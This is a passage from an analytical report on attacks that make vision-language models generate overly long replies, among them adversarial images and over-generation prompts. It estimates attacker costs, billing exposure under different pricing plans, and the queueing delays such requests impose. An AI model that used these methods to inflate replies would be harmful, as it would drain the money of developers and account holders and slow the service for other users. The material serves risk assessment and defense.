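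Every figure in the table is also for an image built on the same model that the victim runs. An image transferred to a different model would need many more uses to break even. If JPPO adds only 7% to a reply, as it did in the median Gemini case, and a normal reply uses as much energy as on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the break-even point rises from 35 uses to about 2,250. A larger hosted model would use more energy per reply, which would lower that number, but the attacker would still need many uses. The victim would also have to process each one in full, and a service that stores its replies could answer identical repeats with almost no computation.

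ChronoPatch has a different kind of building cost, because the attacker pays the provider for each search query. If the budget of 500 queries was per image, and search replies were of roughly normal length, the attacker paid for at least 500 normal replies to build an image that adds 0.376 of a reply each time it is used on Claude. Counting output alone, the image must be used about 1,330 times (500 / 0.376) to add as much output as the attacker bought during the search. The figure is about 1,180 for Gemini and 610 for ChatGPT-5.

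The attacker does even worse in money, because each search query includes the charge for the photo, while the victim would have paid for the photo anyway. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, with a 1,296-token image and a normal reply of 300 tokens, the 500-query search costs about $5.59. Each use of the image adds 0.23 cents to the victim's bill, at the rate found for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it takes about 2,500 uses for the added cost to match the cost of the search. If the 500 queries covered five images, the search cost per image and the break-even point would both fall to a fifth. An attacker who searches through a free public application avoids the charge because the developer pays for the queries, but 500 near-identical uploads are fairly conspicuous.

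An attacker may be able to afford an attack that does not break even. At 266 watts, 80 minutes of work on a graphics card uses about 0.36 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents in most places. A person who wants to hurt a particular company may not mind spending more than the victim loses. The break-even calculation matters mainly for the claim that altered images give an attacker unusual leverage. That claim holds only if the attacker can use an image hundreds or thousands of times or can copy the target model.

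### Asking for a long answer in words

A sender who can type a request for a very long answer has reason to make an altered image only if the image achieves something the request cannot.

The neutral 200-word prompt that Ni and colleagues used as a control lengthened replies far less than JPPO did. On MS-COCO, the average reply from Qwen2.5-VL rose from 80 words to 103 with the neutral prompt and to 441 with JPPO. The average for MiniGPT-4 rose from 53 words to 113 with the neutral prompt and to 385 with JPPO. InstructBLIP's replies became slightly shorter with the neutral prompt but averaged 251 words with JPPO. However, the neutral prompt called for a reserved description rather than every visible detail.

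In an example from Gao and colleagues, a request to describe an unaltered photo in one sentence produced 10 tokens, and a request to describe it in detail produced 223, almost exactly the average length of BLIP-2's replies to verbose images. They used the example to argue that providers need generous output caps because users want answers of different lengths. The example also shows that an ordinary user can get a reply 22 times as long by changing a few words.

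JPPO's results also support this. On BLIP-2, where the normal caption was 8 words, altering only the image produced 83 words and altering only the prompt produced 212. Altering only the prompt also raised estimated energy more than altering only the image on four of the five models (all but Qwen2.5-VL), though the margin was small on two of the four. Altering both raised estimated energy 29% to 84% above the more effective single change, so the image does add something, at least for an attacker with access to the model's internals.

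In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) attacked Phi-3, a small, open, text-only model from Microsoft, with prompts meant to cause very long replies. Like ChronoPatch, their methods learn only from the model's replies, but the attacker must also know how the model divides text into tokens. They measured each reply's length as a multiple of the model's context window, the amount of text the model is designed to handle at once.

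The simpler method evolves prompts of three to seven English-like tokens. These prompts produced replies averaging 1.39 context windows in length, and about a quarter of the trials reached at least two. In the stronger method, a small neural network learns by trial and error to write the prompts. This raised the average to 2.70 context windows, and the token limit cut off the reply in 46% of trials.

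These prompts may work less well on a hosted chat service, because Phi-3 received them as raw text to continue, while chat models are trained to answer a user and stop. Manu and colleagues also did not compare their prompts with a simple request for a long text. Still, the outputs were far longer than any in the commercial image tests, and the attacker needed no image.

Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking text prompt that led a reasoning model to write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the output price of GPT-6 Astra, 20,000 tokens cost $1. By contrast, the largest increase in reply length from an altered image on a commercial service was 81.5%, which would add about 1.2 cents to a 300-token reply at the same price.

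None of the commercial tests compares an altered image with a written request for a long answer on the same service. This comparison would be inexpensive, and until someone runs it, there is little reason to think that an attacker who can send text would gain anything by altering an image. If a written request already produces a reply at the output cap, an altered image cannot make the reply longer.

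### Where an image still adds something

Altered images have a clearer use against applications that accept only photos, such as a receipt scanner, a service that describes photos for blind users or a tool that writes product listings from pictures. These applications may send every upload to the model with the same hidden instruction. That would make a direct search easier, because an image that works once would be paired with the same instruction every time.

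The ChronoPatch tests on commercial services come closest to this situation, since the prompt stayed the same and the attacker saw only finished replies. But the search works as designed only if the application shows the whole reply. A receipt scanner that displays only a total, for example, hides the reply's length. Applications also tend to shrink or recompress uploads, which disturbs the carefully chosen pixels. When Xing and colleagues passed their altered images through JPEG compression, the increase in Qwen3-VL's reply length fell from 111% to 59%.

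The risk is higher when an application with a fixed instruction runs on an open model. An attacker who learns or guesses which model it is can prepare images on a copy, so the large increases measured in white-box tests become relevant. The application's hidden instruction would still differ from the one used to build the image, but LingoLoop still worked, though less well, when the question was reworded.

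An attacker who plants an image for someone else's application to read also cannot type a prompt or see the reply. Any search for an effective alteration therefore has to happen beforehand, on the attacker's own account, with a guess at the model and question the application will use.

The attacker need not guess the user's question exactly, at least for an open model. LingoLoop images lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to all four of the unrelated general-knowledge questions that Fu and colleagues tried, by 119 to 157 tokens on average. At Opus 5.5's output price, 157 tokens cost about a third of a cent, so a planted image would need very many readers to produce a noticeable bill.

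An attacker can also write words into the picture instead of altering its pixels. Xing and colleagues cite work in which visible text in a scene causes the model controlling a robot to reason excessively. Altering pixels works better where the text would be noticed, for example by a moderator who reviews uploads or by software that reads the text in images and filters out instructions.

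## Who pays for a longer reply

A longer reply takes more computing, and on some services the attacker pays for it. Ni and colleagues argue that attacks such as JPPO matter most where the sender does not pay the added cost of serving one more request. Their examples are flat-rate and fixed-price services, free quotas, subscriptions, internal company services and services whose customers share hardware. They write that on a service that meters all use, the attack may mainly raise the attacker's own bill. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that for an attacker who pays by the token, an attack is worthwhile only if the damage outweighs the cost.

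Metering protects other people's money only when the person who sends a request also pays for it. The travel application that captions its visitors' photos may run on a fully metered account, but a visitor who uploads an altered photo pays nothing for the reply. Ni and colleagues do not list this case, but it fits their criterion as well as any they do list.

The attacker's own expense per request is

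(building cost / number of uses) + charge for the request.

The attacker pays the first part under every billing plan. The second part ranges from the full price of the tokens to nothing, depending on the plan.

### What appears on the bill

The input charge covers agents' screenshots and fetched web pages as well as the photos that users upload. Anthropic bills any web page that a Claude model fetches at the standard token rates. An average page is about 2,500 tokens, and a long research paper is about 125,000.

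OpenAI bills a model's reasoning as output, although developers cannot read it, and says a reply can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, an 80-token caption costs less than a tenth of a cent by itself, but about 3.1 cents if the model first generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

The output cap also covers reasoning. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible answer. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers who are new to these models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. That suits difficult tasks, but a captioning application needs far less, and the excess gives an attacker room to run up the developer's bill. At the same price, a 25,000-token reply costs 25 cents, while a 1,024-token reply costs about a cent.

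Retries can multiply the charge. An application that treats a truncated caption as a failure may send the photo again, and an altered photo may well produce another reply that reaches the cap. If three attempts all reach it, the developer pays for three full-length replies without getting a complete caption.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, shows how hard such charges can be to trace. The developer expected paragraphs of 105 to 135 tokens but found about 256,000 billed tokens missing from the application's records. The program made up to three attempts per request and recorded only the successful ones. At OpenAI's listed price for GPT-5.2, the missing tokens would cost about $3.60. There was no sign of an attack. The cause is unclear, since the developer's output cap of 300 tokens should have prevented replies of that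 size.

Cancelling a reply partway through can save only the cost of tokens the model has not yet written. The provider has already computed the others, so a developer who stops a runaway caption after 10,000 tokens will probably have to pay for those 10,000 unless the contract says otherwise. If a visitor closes the page, the developer may save nothing, because the application's server can leave the request running.

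The account holder usually pays, even for use that someone else caused. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* states that the company bills all use across an organization together, regardless of who consumed it. A developer's metered account works much the same way, because the provider receives requests from the developer's application and cannot directly tell which visitor is behind each one. For the same reason, a stolen access key can be very expensive for its owner.

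### Seven billing arrangements

Attackers who use their own metered accounts mostly harm themselves, because they pay for the longer replies. At $10 per million tokens, a reply of 65,536 tokens costs the attacker about 66 cents, all of which goes to the provider. The attacker can harm others only by slowing down other users' requests, and Wang and colleagues found that simply making replies longer isn't an effective way to do this on servers with continuous batching.

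On a public application, the developer pays for the attacker's tokens and the provider receives its usual revenue. The application's other users may also have to wait, because providers limit how fast each account can use the service and the attacker's uploads count toward the developer's limit. Anthropic sets these limits according to the customer's usage tier.

Whoever offers a free tier bears the loss, which means the provider for its own chat product and the developer for an application built on a metered model. The size of the loss depends heavily on how the free allowance works. Anthropic gives new developers a small amount of free credit. Longer replies use up the credit sooner, so an attacker would have to open more accounts to cost the company more than that amount. If the allowance is instead a number of messages, an attacker can make each message cost more without using up the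 allowance faster.

The same distinction applies to flat monthly subscriptions, which may limit either messages or tokens. If a plan allows 1,000 messages a month and replies normally run to 300 tokens, the provider generates 300,000 tokens for a subscriber who uses the full allowance, or about a million if every reply reaches a cap of 1,024. A plan that allows 300,000 tokens costs the provider roughly the same whether replies are short or long. An attacker on that plan has no reason to alter images to lengthen replies, because ordinary requests can also exhaust the allowance.

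Some large customers reserve capacity by paying in advance for a fixed amount of a provider's computing. A longer reply adds nothing to their bill as long as there is room for it. Once the capacity is full, the customer's users have to wait unless the customer buys more or sends the excess requests to a metered service. Other companies are usually unaffected because the capacity is set aside for one customer.

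A company that hosts an open model itself is in a similar position, except that it also pays for electricity and maintains the machines. It isn't billed by the token, so the first sign of an attack may be slow replies or a need for more accelerators, and the cost is harder to attribute to particular requests.

When an agent reads a planted image, its user or the user's employer pays for both the input and the reply.

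An agent's long reply can also be billed more than once, because later steps usually include the earlier text as input. Suppose a planted image adds 10,000 tokens of visible text to one step, and the agent then takes 20 more steps. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, the extra text costs 10 cents as output and another 40 cents as input to the later steps. Anthropic charges much less for input that it has already stored, which would reduce the 40 cents to about 6 cents. This example assumes a far larger effect than anyone has measured for an altered image on a commercial service.

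| Arrangement | Who sends the request | Who pays for the extra tokens | Who may wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own metered account | Attacker | Attacker | Other customers on the same accelerators |
| Developer's public application | Attacker, through the application | Developer | The application's users, and possibly the provider's other customers |
| Free tier | Attacker | Provider or developer, whichever offers it | Other users of the service |
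| Flat subscription | Attacker, as a subscriber | Provider, up to the plan's limits | Other customers |
| Reserved capacity | Attacker, through the customer's application | Customer, in advance | The customer's own users |
| Self-hosted model | Attacker, through the operator's application | Operator, through hardware and electricity | The operator's own users |
| Agent that reads strangers' images | Agent, on its user's behalf | Holder of the agent's account | The agent's user |

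Services often combine these arrangements. A business might sell its customers a flat subscription while paying a provider by the token. If a subscriber sends altered images that lengthen the replies, the provider earns more, the subscriber pays the same, and the business covers the extra charge.

An internal service can stop for lack of money while the hardware is working normally. On Enterprise plans that companies buy without a salesperson, Anthropic charges all use to one prepaid balance, and everyone loses access when it reaches zero. One employee whose agent generated very long replies could therefore cut off colleagues until somebody bought more credit. On plans arranged through the sales team, Anthropic bills use monthly, so the same behaviour would raise the bill without interrupting anyone. Both kinds of plan offer spending limits, which can change who is affected and whether they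 lose access or money.

### From flat prices to metered use

In 2025 and 2026, several companies shifted the cost of heavy use to their customers. They cited coding agents, limited capacity and shared accounts, and none mentioned altered images. The changes still affect these attacks because they reduce the number of services where a sender can generate a lot of text at the provider's expense.

Anthropic's subscriptions show how large that expense could be. In its July 2025 announcement of weekly limits, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that some customers ran Claude Code, its programming agent, around the clock, and that one used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan." If that means at least $20,000, the customer received usage worth at least 100 times the fee. No altered-image attack on a commercial service has come close to that ratio, and this customer apparently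 only had to leave the software running.

The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* describes two weekly limits that took effect on 28 August 2025, one covering all models and another for Claude Opus 4. They were added to an existing limit that reset every five hours. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

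The limits were still generous. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, most customers on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so this was enough to run one or two sessions continuously. Anthropic also told subscribers that constant background use was affecting capacity for everyone, which suggests that the harm was not purely financial.

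Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* reports that subscribers on the Max plans could buy additional use at Anthropic's standard metered rates. The subscription fee covered a limited amount of use, and customers who wanted more paid according to how much extra they used.

In April 2026, Anthropic excluded outside agent software from its subscriptions. The best-known example was OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on models from different companies. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that customers could still use Claude models with such software but had to pay through a metered developer account or a separate pay-as-you-go system. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*.

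The Next Web (2026) describes the old arrangement as a subsidy and reports that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, which would be up to $1,000 a month for someone on a $20 plan. A planted image that lengthened an OpenClaw agent's replies would now add to the user's own bill, whereas before April it would have used up part of the subscriber's allowance and Anthropic would have paid for the computing.

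GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, made a broader change to the pricing of its coding assistant, Copilot. Customers had been paying by the request, so a quick question and a session of several hours could cost them the same. GitHub (2026) wrote that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could no longer sustain this. From 1 June 2026, GitHub charged for input, output and stored input on Copilot plans at each model's listed rates.

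The subscription fees stayed the same, but they now buy a fixed amount of credit. The $10 plan includes $10 of credit a month and the $39 plan includes $39, so at list prices the subsidy for heavy use is gone. Automatic code completions don't consume credit, though, and people on annual plans can keep request-based pricing until their plans expire. Copilot also no longer moves customers to a cheaper model when they use up their allowance.

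Business plans have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's older Enterprise seats included a usage allowance, but its current ones include no usage, and Anthropic moves existing customers to the new system when they renew. On eligible ChatGPT Enterprise agreements, OpenAI replaced per-message pricing with per-token pricing. Under per-message pricing, an 80-token reply cost the customer as much as a 20,000-token reply from the same model, which is the kind of pricing Ni and colleagues had in mind.

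Metering limits what the provider can lose, but not necessarily what the customer can lose. In *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, OpenAI warns administrators that choosing "No limit" lets use beyond the plan continue but does not make it free, so the organization may have to pay for it. A business that moves from flat per-seat pricing to such a plan takes on a risk that the provider previously bore.

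Flat-rate plans still exist. Individuals can subscribe to Claude for a monthly fee, and OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes business seats that come with their own usage limits and can be extended with credits. But few of these products still offer a fixed price with no effective limit on the amount of text, the combination that would suit an attacker best.

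### The bill for a million captions a day

Consider a larger captioning service that processes a million photos a day and pays $10 per million output tokens. That is the price of GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's price list. If a normal caption has 80 tokens, the output costs

1,000,000 × 80 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $800 a day.

Now suppose that 1% of the photos, or 10,000 a day, produce longer replies. The added cost is

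10,000 × (new length − 80) × $10 / 1,000,000.

If these replies reach 512 tokens, roughly the effect JPPO had on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the bill rises by about $43. If they reach 65,536 tokens, it rises by about $6,550. A limit that high is plausible, since Wang and colleagues give about 65,000 tokens as the maximum output of Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Length of the affected replies | Extra output tokens per day | Extra cost per day |
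|---|---|---|
| 110 tokens | 0.3 million | $3 |
| 512 tokens | 4.3 million | $43 |
| 1,024 tokens | 9.4 million | $94 |
| 25,000 tokens | 249 million | $2,492 |
| 65,536 tokens | 655 million | $6,546 |

The first row uses the 37.6% increase that Xing and colleagues found for ChronoPatch on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their largest result on a commercial service, 81.5% on ChatGPT-5, would add only $6.52 a day. The typical 7% increase that JPPO produced on Gemini would add 56 cents. The lower rows show the cost that the output cap would permit, but the evidence from commercial services suggests an increase of a few dollars a day.

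The 25,000-token row uses the allowance OpenAI recommends to developers starting out with reasoning models. If a developer copied that number into a captioning service and never reduced it, the possible loss would be 26 times as large as with a cap of 1,024. An altered image wouldn't necessarily produce a reply that long, but without a lower cap the developer would be relying on the model to stop sooner.

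Including the cost of photos makes the smaller attacks look even less important. At $2 per million input tokens, a million photos of 1,296 tokens each add $2,592 a day, which brings the normal daily bill to $3,392. Replies of 512 tokens raise that bill by 1.3%, which a developer could easily mistake for a busy day, while replies of 65,536 tokens nearly triple it.

The largest case would be hard to achieve in practice. At the benchmark limit of 80 milliseconds per output token, each reply would take about 87 minutes, and many applications would time out long before then. The attacker would also have to supply 10,000 photos a day, or about seven a minute, and every one would have to trigger a reply of that length. If the replies instead averaged 23,845 tokens, as in the longest test of LingoLoop, they would add about $2,380 a day.

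A developer who tracks the median caption length could miss the increase. In the largest case, 99% of the replies still have 80 tokens, so the median stays at 80 while the average rises to about 735. The developer would notice the problem much sooner by tracking the total bill or the number of replies that reach the cap.

The added cost is proportional to the model's price per output token. At OpenAI's list prices, 10,000 replies of 65,536 tokens each would add about $327 a day on GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.50 per million output tokens, and nearly $33,000 a day on GPT-6 Astra, which costs $50.

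### Price and computing cost

All of these amounts are prices a customer pays. The provider's computing cost is what it spends on the accelerators, electricity and other resources that the extra tokens use. Providers do not publish this cost for each model, and their prices also have to help cover research, staff and any profit.

The difference determines whether an attack hurts the provider financially. In the largest captioning case, the developer pays an extra $6,546. If, for illustration, computing accounts for half of that price, the provider spends $3,273 to generate the tokens and keeps the other $3,273. If the same replies went to a subscriber on a flat plan, the provider would spend the $3,273 and receive nothing extra. Anthropic's $200 subscriber is a real example of a flat-plan case, although the "tens of thousands" probably refers to metered prices, in which case the company's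 actual cost may have been much lower.

Prices are an imperfect guide to computing cost, even for a single model. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 at normal speed, $10 if the customer can wait for batch processing, and $40 in a faster mode. Some of this range probably reflects differences in cost, because a provider can run batch work in quiet periods, and faster replies may mean that fewer requests can share an accelerator. But customers who need speed may also be willing to pay more for it, and the prices alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

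Generating each new token requires more memory reading when the earlier text is longer, which raises the provider's cost. Anthropic still charges the same rate per token on its recent models for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Under its Enterprise rates, OpenAI generally charges double for input and 1.5 times as much for output once the input passes 272,000 tokens. OpenAI's pricing follows the rising cost more closely, at least in direction.

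For an operator that owns its hardware, the marginal cost of a reply depends on how busy the machines are. An accelerator that would otherwise sit idle can generate an attacker's tokens for little more than the price of electricity. When the machines are full, the same tokens displace useful work or force the operator to rent more capacity. The same reply can therefore cost the operator much more at noon than at three in the morning, even though a metered customer would pay the same at either time.

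Ni and colleagues served Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four consumer graphics cards and calculated how much extra card time the attacks took, which few studies report. For MS-COCO photos, 1,000 JPPO requests added 6.6 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for 1,000 verbose images. For ImageNet, the figures were 5.3 and 1.7 hours.

By the paper's energy estimates, 1,000 JPPO requests would also use about 1.2 additional kilowatt-hours on the graphics card, which costs well under a dollar in most places. The extra hours of card time matter more than the electricity. Those requests generated roughly 400,000 more tokens than normal ones would have, and a provider charging $10 per million tokens would bill about $4 for them. The extra card time would cost the operator more than $4 if it paid over about 60 cents per hour for each card.

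A large provider's costs would be quite different. Judging from the reported timings, each card in the experiment served one request at a time, whereas a provider serves many together at a lower cost per request. But a model that sells for $10 per million output tokens is probably much larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The measurement is most informative for a small company that hosts its own open model on similar cards, where an attack uses hours of hardware time and brings in no revenue.

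## How a few slow requests lengthen the queue for everyone

A machine generating a long reply to an attacker has less capacity for everyone else's requests. How long other users wait depends heavily on how busy the machines were before the attack.

### Why delay rises sharply near full use

Consider one machine that answers requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Its utilization, written ρ, is the fraction of time it spends working. In the simplest model of such a queue, requests arrive at random moments and vary widely in length, and the average time from arrival to finished reply is

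service time / (1 − ρ),

where the service time is how long the machine itself needs for a request. A request therefore takes twice its service time at 50% utilization, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%, as Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*. Moving from 50% to 55% adds about a fifth of a service time, while the same step from 90% to 95% adds ten.

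Requests sometimes arrive in clusters and form a queue, which the machine can clear only in time that would otherwise be idle. At 95% utilization, only 5% of its time is idle. When the load exceeds the machine's capacity, the queue grows for as long as that load lasts.

Long requests do more damage than their share of the work suggests. *GAUSS* (2026), which describes a simulator for planning model servers, gives a formula that allows for any mix of lengths:

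average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the number of requests per second and E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. Because of the squaring, a request that takes five times as long counts 25 times as much. A new arrival is also disproportionately likely to find a long request in progress, since long requests occupy the machine for more of the time.

In Ni and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MS-COCO photos, a normal request took 4.61 seconds and a JPPO request took 24.03. If normal requests all take exactly 4.61 seconds and keep a single graphics card 80% busy, the average wait is 9.2 seconds. Adding JPPO requests until they make up 2% of the traffic raises utilization to 88.5% and the average wait to 24.9 seconds. The same amount of extra work from normal requests would raise the average wait only to 17.8 seconds.

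Requests wait less often when several machines share one queue, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) uses the standard formula for this to plan capacity. At 80% utilization, the formula gives about 60% of requests waiting with four machines, but only about 2% with a hundred. A large provider can therefore run its machines closer to full use before its customers notice delays.

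### When a slowdown becomes a failure

An amplification factor describes only one component, so a service can fail or survive at the same factor. Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine the outcome: the slowed stage's share of total time, spare capacity, existing caps, accumulation, sharing, and how the system handles a late result.

If a service works in consecutive stages and an attack slows one of them by a factor A, the whole request slows by

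1 + f(A − 1),

where f is that stage's normal share of the total time. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a self-driving car's cameras that slowed object tracking by a factor of 454 but the whole camera system by only 28. Those averages fit a tracking stage that normally takes about 6% of the time.

A request that normally takes T seconds misses a deadline of D seconds only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

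Suppose a captioning application normally takes 6 seconds per photo, including 4.61 seconds for the model to run, and gives up after 20 seconds. The model would have to take just over 4 times as long to cause a failure. JPPO would cause one because it increases the model's time by a factor of 5.2, but verbose images increase it by a factor of only 2.4. With a limit of 30 seconds, neither attack would cause a failure.

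The output cap also restricts A. If a reply that reaches the cap still arrives in time, no further changes to the image can make it late. But generous caps are common. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

Reaching a cap or a timeout replaces delay with another kind of failure, such as a truncated caption or a refused request. Refusal can be the better outcome. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes a production system in which two overloaded copies of a classification model timed out every request, one for four minutes and the other for two. The operators later limited how many requests each copy accepted. After the first refusals under the new limit, the service went at least 151 hours without a timeout.

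The effect of a late result depends on the application. A travel website can show a photo without its caption, but a self-driving car may crash. In simulated driving, the camera attack caused crashes about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues note that a similar delay would cause a loss of service in a car designed to stop safely.

Slow requests accumulate on a server that users share, so they also harm people who never sent an altered image. *GateDrain* (2026) reports that an attack that roughly doubled the computing work raised normal users' P99 latency about tenfold, because the extra work pushed the server to its capacity limit.

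### Four graphics cards at 80% load

Ni and colleagues measured this effect on four graphics cards. Each card ran its own copy of the model, and all four took requests from one first-come, first-served queue. Normal requests arrived at random, at a rate that kept the cards 80% busy, and the researchers added attack requests on top. They ignored the first 500 requests, recorded the next 5,000, and repeated each test with three sets of arrival times. They turned off batching and the reuse of stored replies, so each card worked on one request at a time and computed every reply in full.

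The table shows what share of requests had to be attacks before the cards could no longer keep up. It also shows how much normal users' P95 latency (the delay that 95% of requests do not exceed) rose at the largest attack share the cards could still handle.

| Model and photos | Attack | Overload begins at | P95 latency, compared with no attack | Extra card-hours per 1,000 attack requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
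| Qwen2.5-VL, MS-COCO | Verbose images | 9–10% | 1.82× | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MS-COCO | JPPO | 4–5% | 1.94× | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ImageNet | Verbose images | 9–10% | 1.73× | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ImageNet | JPPO | 5–6% | 2.37× | 5.28 |
| BLIP-2, MS-COCO | Verbose images | 0.75–1% | 37.1× | 3.05 |
| BLIP-2, MS-COCO | JPPO | 0.5–0.75% | 55.9× | 4.92 |
| BLIP-2, ImageNet | Verbose images | 1–1.25% | 35.2× | 3.17 |
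| BLIP-2, ImageNet | JPPO | 0.5–0.75% | 58.8× | 6.11 |

BLIP-2's latency rises so sharply because it normally generates captions so quickly. A normal MS-COCO request takes 0.42 seconds, so one JPPO request occupies a GPU for as long as 47 normal requests. If the normal P95 latency is about one second, as estimated with the standard formula, a 56-fold increase means a wait of about a minute.

The Qwen2.5-VL delays look too low. When JPPO requests make up 4% of the total, the cards are about 97% busy, and the usual approximation for a pool of four predicts a roughly tenfold rise in P95 latency, but the measured latency only doubled. Each run covered just under two hours of traffic, which may have been too short for the queue to reach its long-run length. The 6.60 card-hours also exceed the roughly 5.4 implied by the single-card timings, so JPPO requests may have run somewhat longer in this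 test.

Latency rose much further once the cards were overloaded. In a separate run on MS-COCO photos, JPPO requests made up 5% of the total. The load on Qwen2.5-VL was 104% of capacity, and normal users' P95 latency was 42.9 times its usual level. The attack requests took up 23.5% of the cards' working time. For BLIP-2, a 0.75% share of JPPO requests brought the load to 110% of capacity and increased P95 latency 109-fold. These multiples depend on how long the test lasts, because an overloaded queue keeps growing.

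At 104% load, each card receives 62.4 minutes of work every hour, so a request that arrives at the end of the hour waits about 2.4 minutes longer. If the attack then stops, the cards again have a fifth of their time to spare and can clear that backlog in about 12 minutes.

This assumes that users wait, but many applications give up after a set time and send the request again, which adds work just when the machines are behind. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which retries kept refilling the queue after a burst of traffic ended. The server did not recover in the next 12 minutes, although new calls arrived at only 60% of its capacity. The paper also cites an engineer's test in which retries after an 8-second timeout raised the load by 35%, enough to overload machines that were 80% busy.

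Unfinished work can have the same effect without retries. According to *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026), a temporary surge can leave a service for AI agents degraded even after requests return to a rate it previously handled, because the active sessions that have accumulated keep it degraded. An attacker might therefore need to overload the service only briefly.

### The share of traffic that causes overload

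A short calculation gives the overload points in the table. Normal requests use a fraction ρ of the pool's capacity. If attack requests make up a share s of all traffic, there are s/(1 − s) of them for every normal request, and each takes A times as long. Overload begins when the two kinds of work together fill the pool:

ρ + ρ × A × s/(1 − s) = 1,

which rearranges to

s/(1 − s) = (1 − ρ) / (ρ × A).

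For JPPO on Qwen2.5-VL, A is 24.03 / 4.61 = 5.21. At 80% utilization, the right-hand side is 0.2 / (0.8 × 5.21) = 0.048, so s is about 4.6%. For verbose images, A is 10.88 / 4.61 = 2.36, and s is about 9.6% at the same utilization.

Both results fall inside the reported ranges, but they do not independently confirm those ranges, because Ni and colleagues also calculated the load from average service times to classify each share as stable or overloaded. Their evidence comes from the measured service times and delays.

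The formula also shows what spare capacity buys:

| Requests added | A | 50% busy | 60% busy | 80% busy | 90% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal requests | 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Verbose images, Qwen2.5-VL | 2.36 | 29.8% | 22.0% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL | 5.21 | 16.1% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Verbose images, BLIP-2 | 28.7 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| JPPO, BLIP-2 | 46.6 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.53% | 0.24% |

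An operator who runs Qwen2.5-VL at 50% utilization instead of 80% can handle about three and a half times as large a share of JPPO requests in its traffic, but needs 60% more cards to serve the same normal traffic.

Overloading BLIP-2 takes about as much effort as overloading Qwen2.5-VL, although the small percentages for BLIP-2 make it look easier. At 80% utilization, four cards have spare capacity equal to 0.8 of a card. To fill it, an attacker has to send 2.0 JPPO requests a minute to Qwen2.5-VL or 2.5 to BLIP-2. The share is much lower on BLIP-2 only because its four cards handle about 457 normal requests a minute, compared with about 42 for Qwen2.5-VL. Overloading the Qwen2.5-VL cards with normal photos would take just over 10 extra requests a minute.

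An attacker would gain little over sending normal requests with the much smaller increases measured on commercial services. If service time grows in proportion to reply length, JPPO's typical 7% increase on Gemini lowers the share of traffic an attacker needs to overload the service from 20% to 18.9%, and ChronoPatch's 81.5% increase on ChatGPT-5 lowers it to 12.1%.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested text prompts that make reasoning models generate very long reasoning. With an output cap of about 32,000 tokens, these hostile prompts took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of requests, and 48.3% when they made up 5%.

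### How much spare capacity services keep

Operators need spare capacity even without attackers, because demand changes faster than they can add machines. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak load over a week was 1.7 to 4.1 times the average in three records of real traffic. Starting another copy of a model takes minutes. One commercial system that adds and removes copies automatically aims for 60% utilization by default. At that level, JPPO requests would overload Qwen2.5-VL if they reached 11.3% of its traffic.

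If an attack lasts longer than it takes to start new machines, automatic scaling shortens the delay, but the operator pays for the additional capacity.

Rarely used models can have even more idle time. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of traffic on 1,100 production accelerators serving such models. They estimate, as an idealized upper limit, that the operator could have lent out about 38% of the accelerators' time if a sleeping model could resume work within seconds. With a four-minute restart, less than 8% would have been available. Idle machines elsewhere in a company therefore help against a sudden attack only if the operator can reassign them quickly.

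A queue can also form at one machine while average utilization is low. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed two one-hour recordings of requests from AI agents on a small group of accelerators. Average utilization was only 29% in one recording and 45% in the other, but waiting made up 25% and 49% of the time to first token when the system sent every request in a session to the same machine. A scheduler that moved work away from overloaded machines reduced those shares to 13% and 31%. An attacker whose requests all go to one machine could therefore delay that machine's other users while the rest of the pool has spare capacity.

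### Why a large service would behave differently

Two JPPO requests a minute can overload four graphics cards, but overloading a pool of 4,000 cards at the same utilization would take about 2,000 a minute. The required share of traffic is the same, but an attacker sending that many requests is more likely to hit per-account limits.

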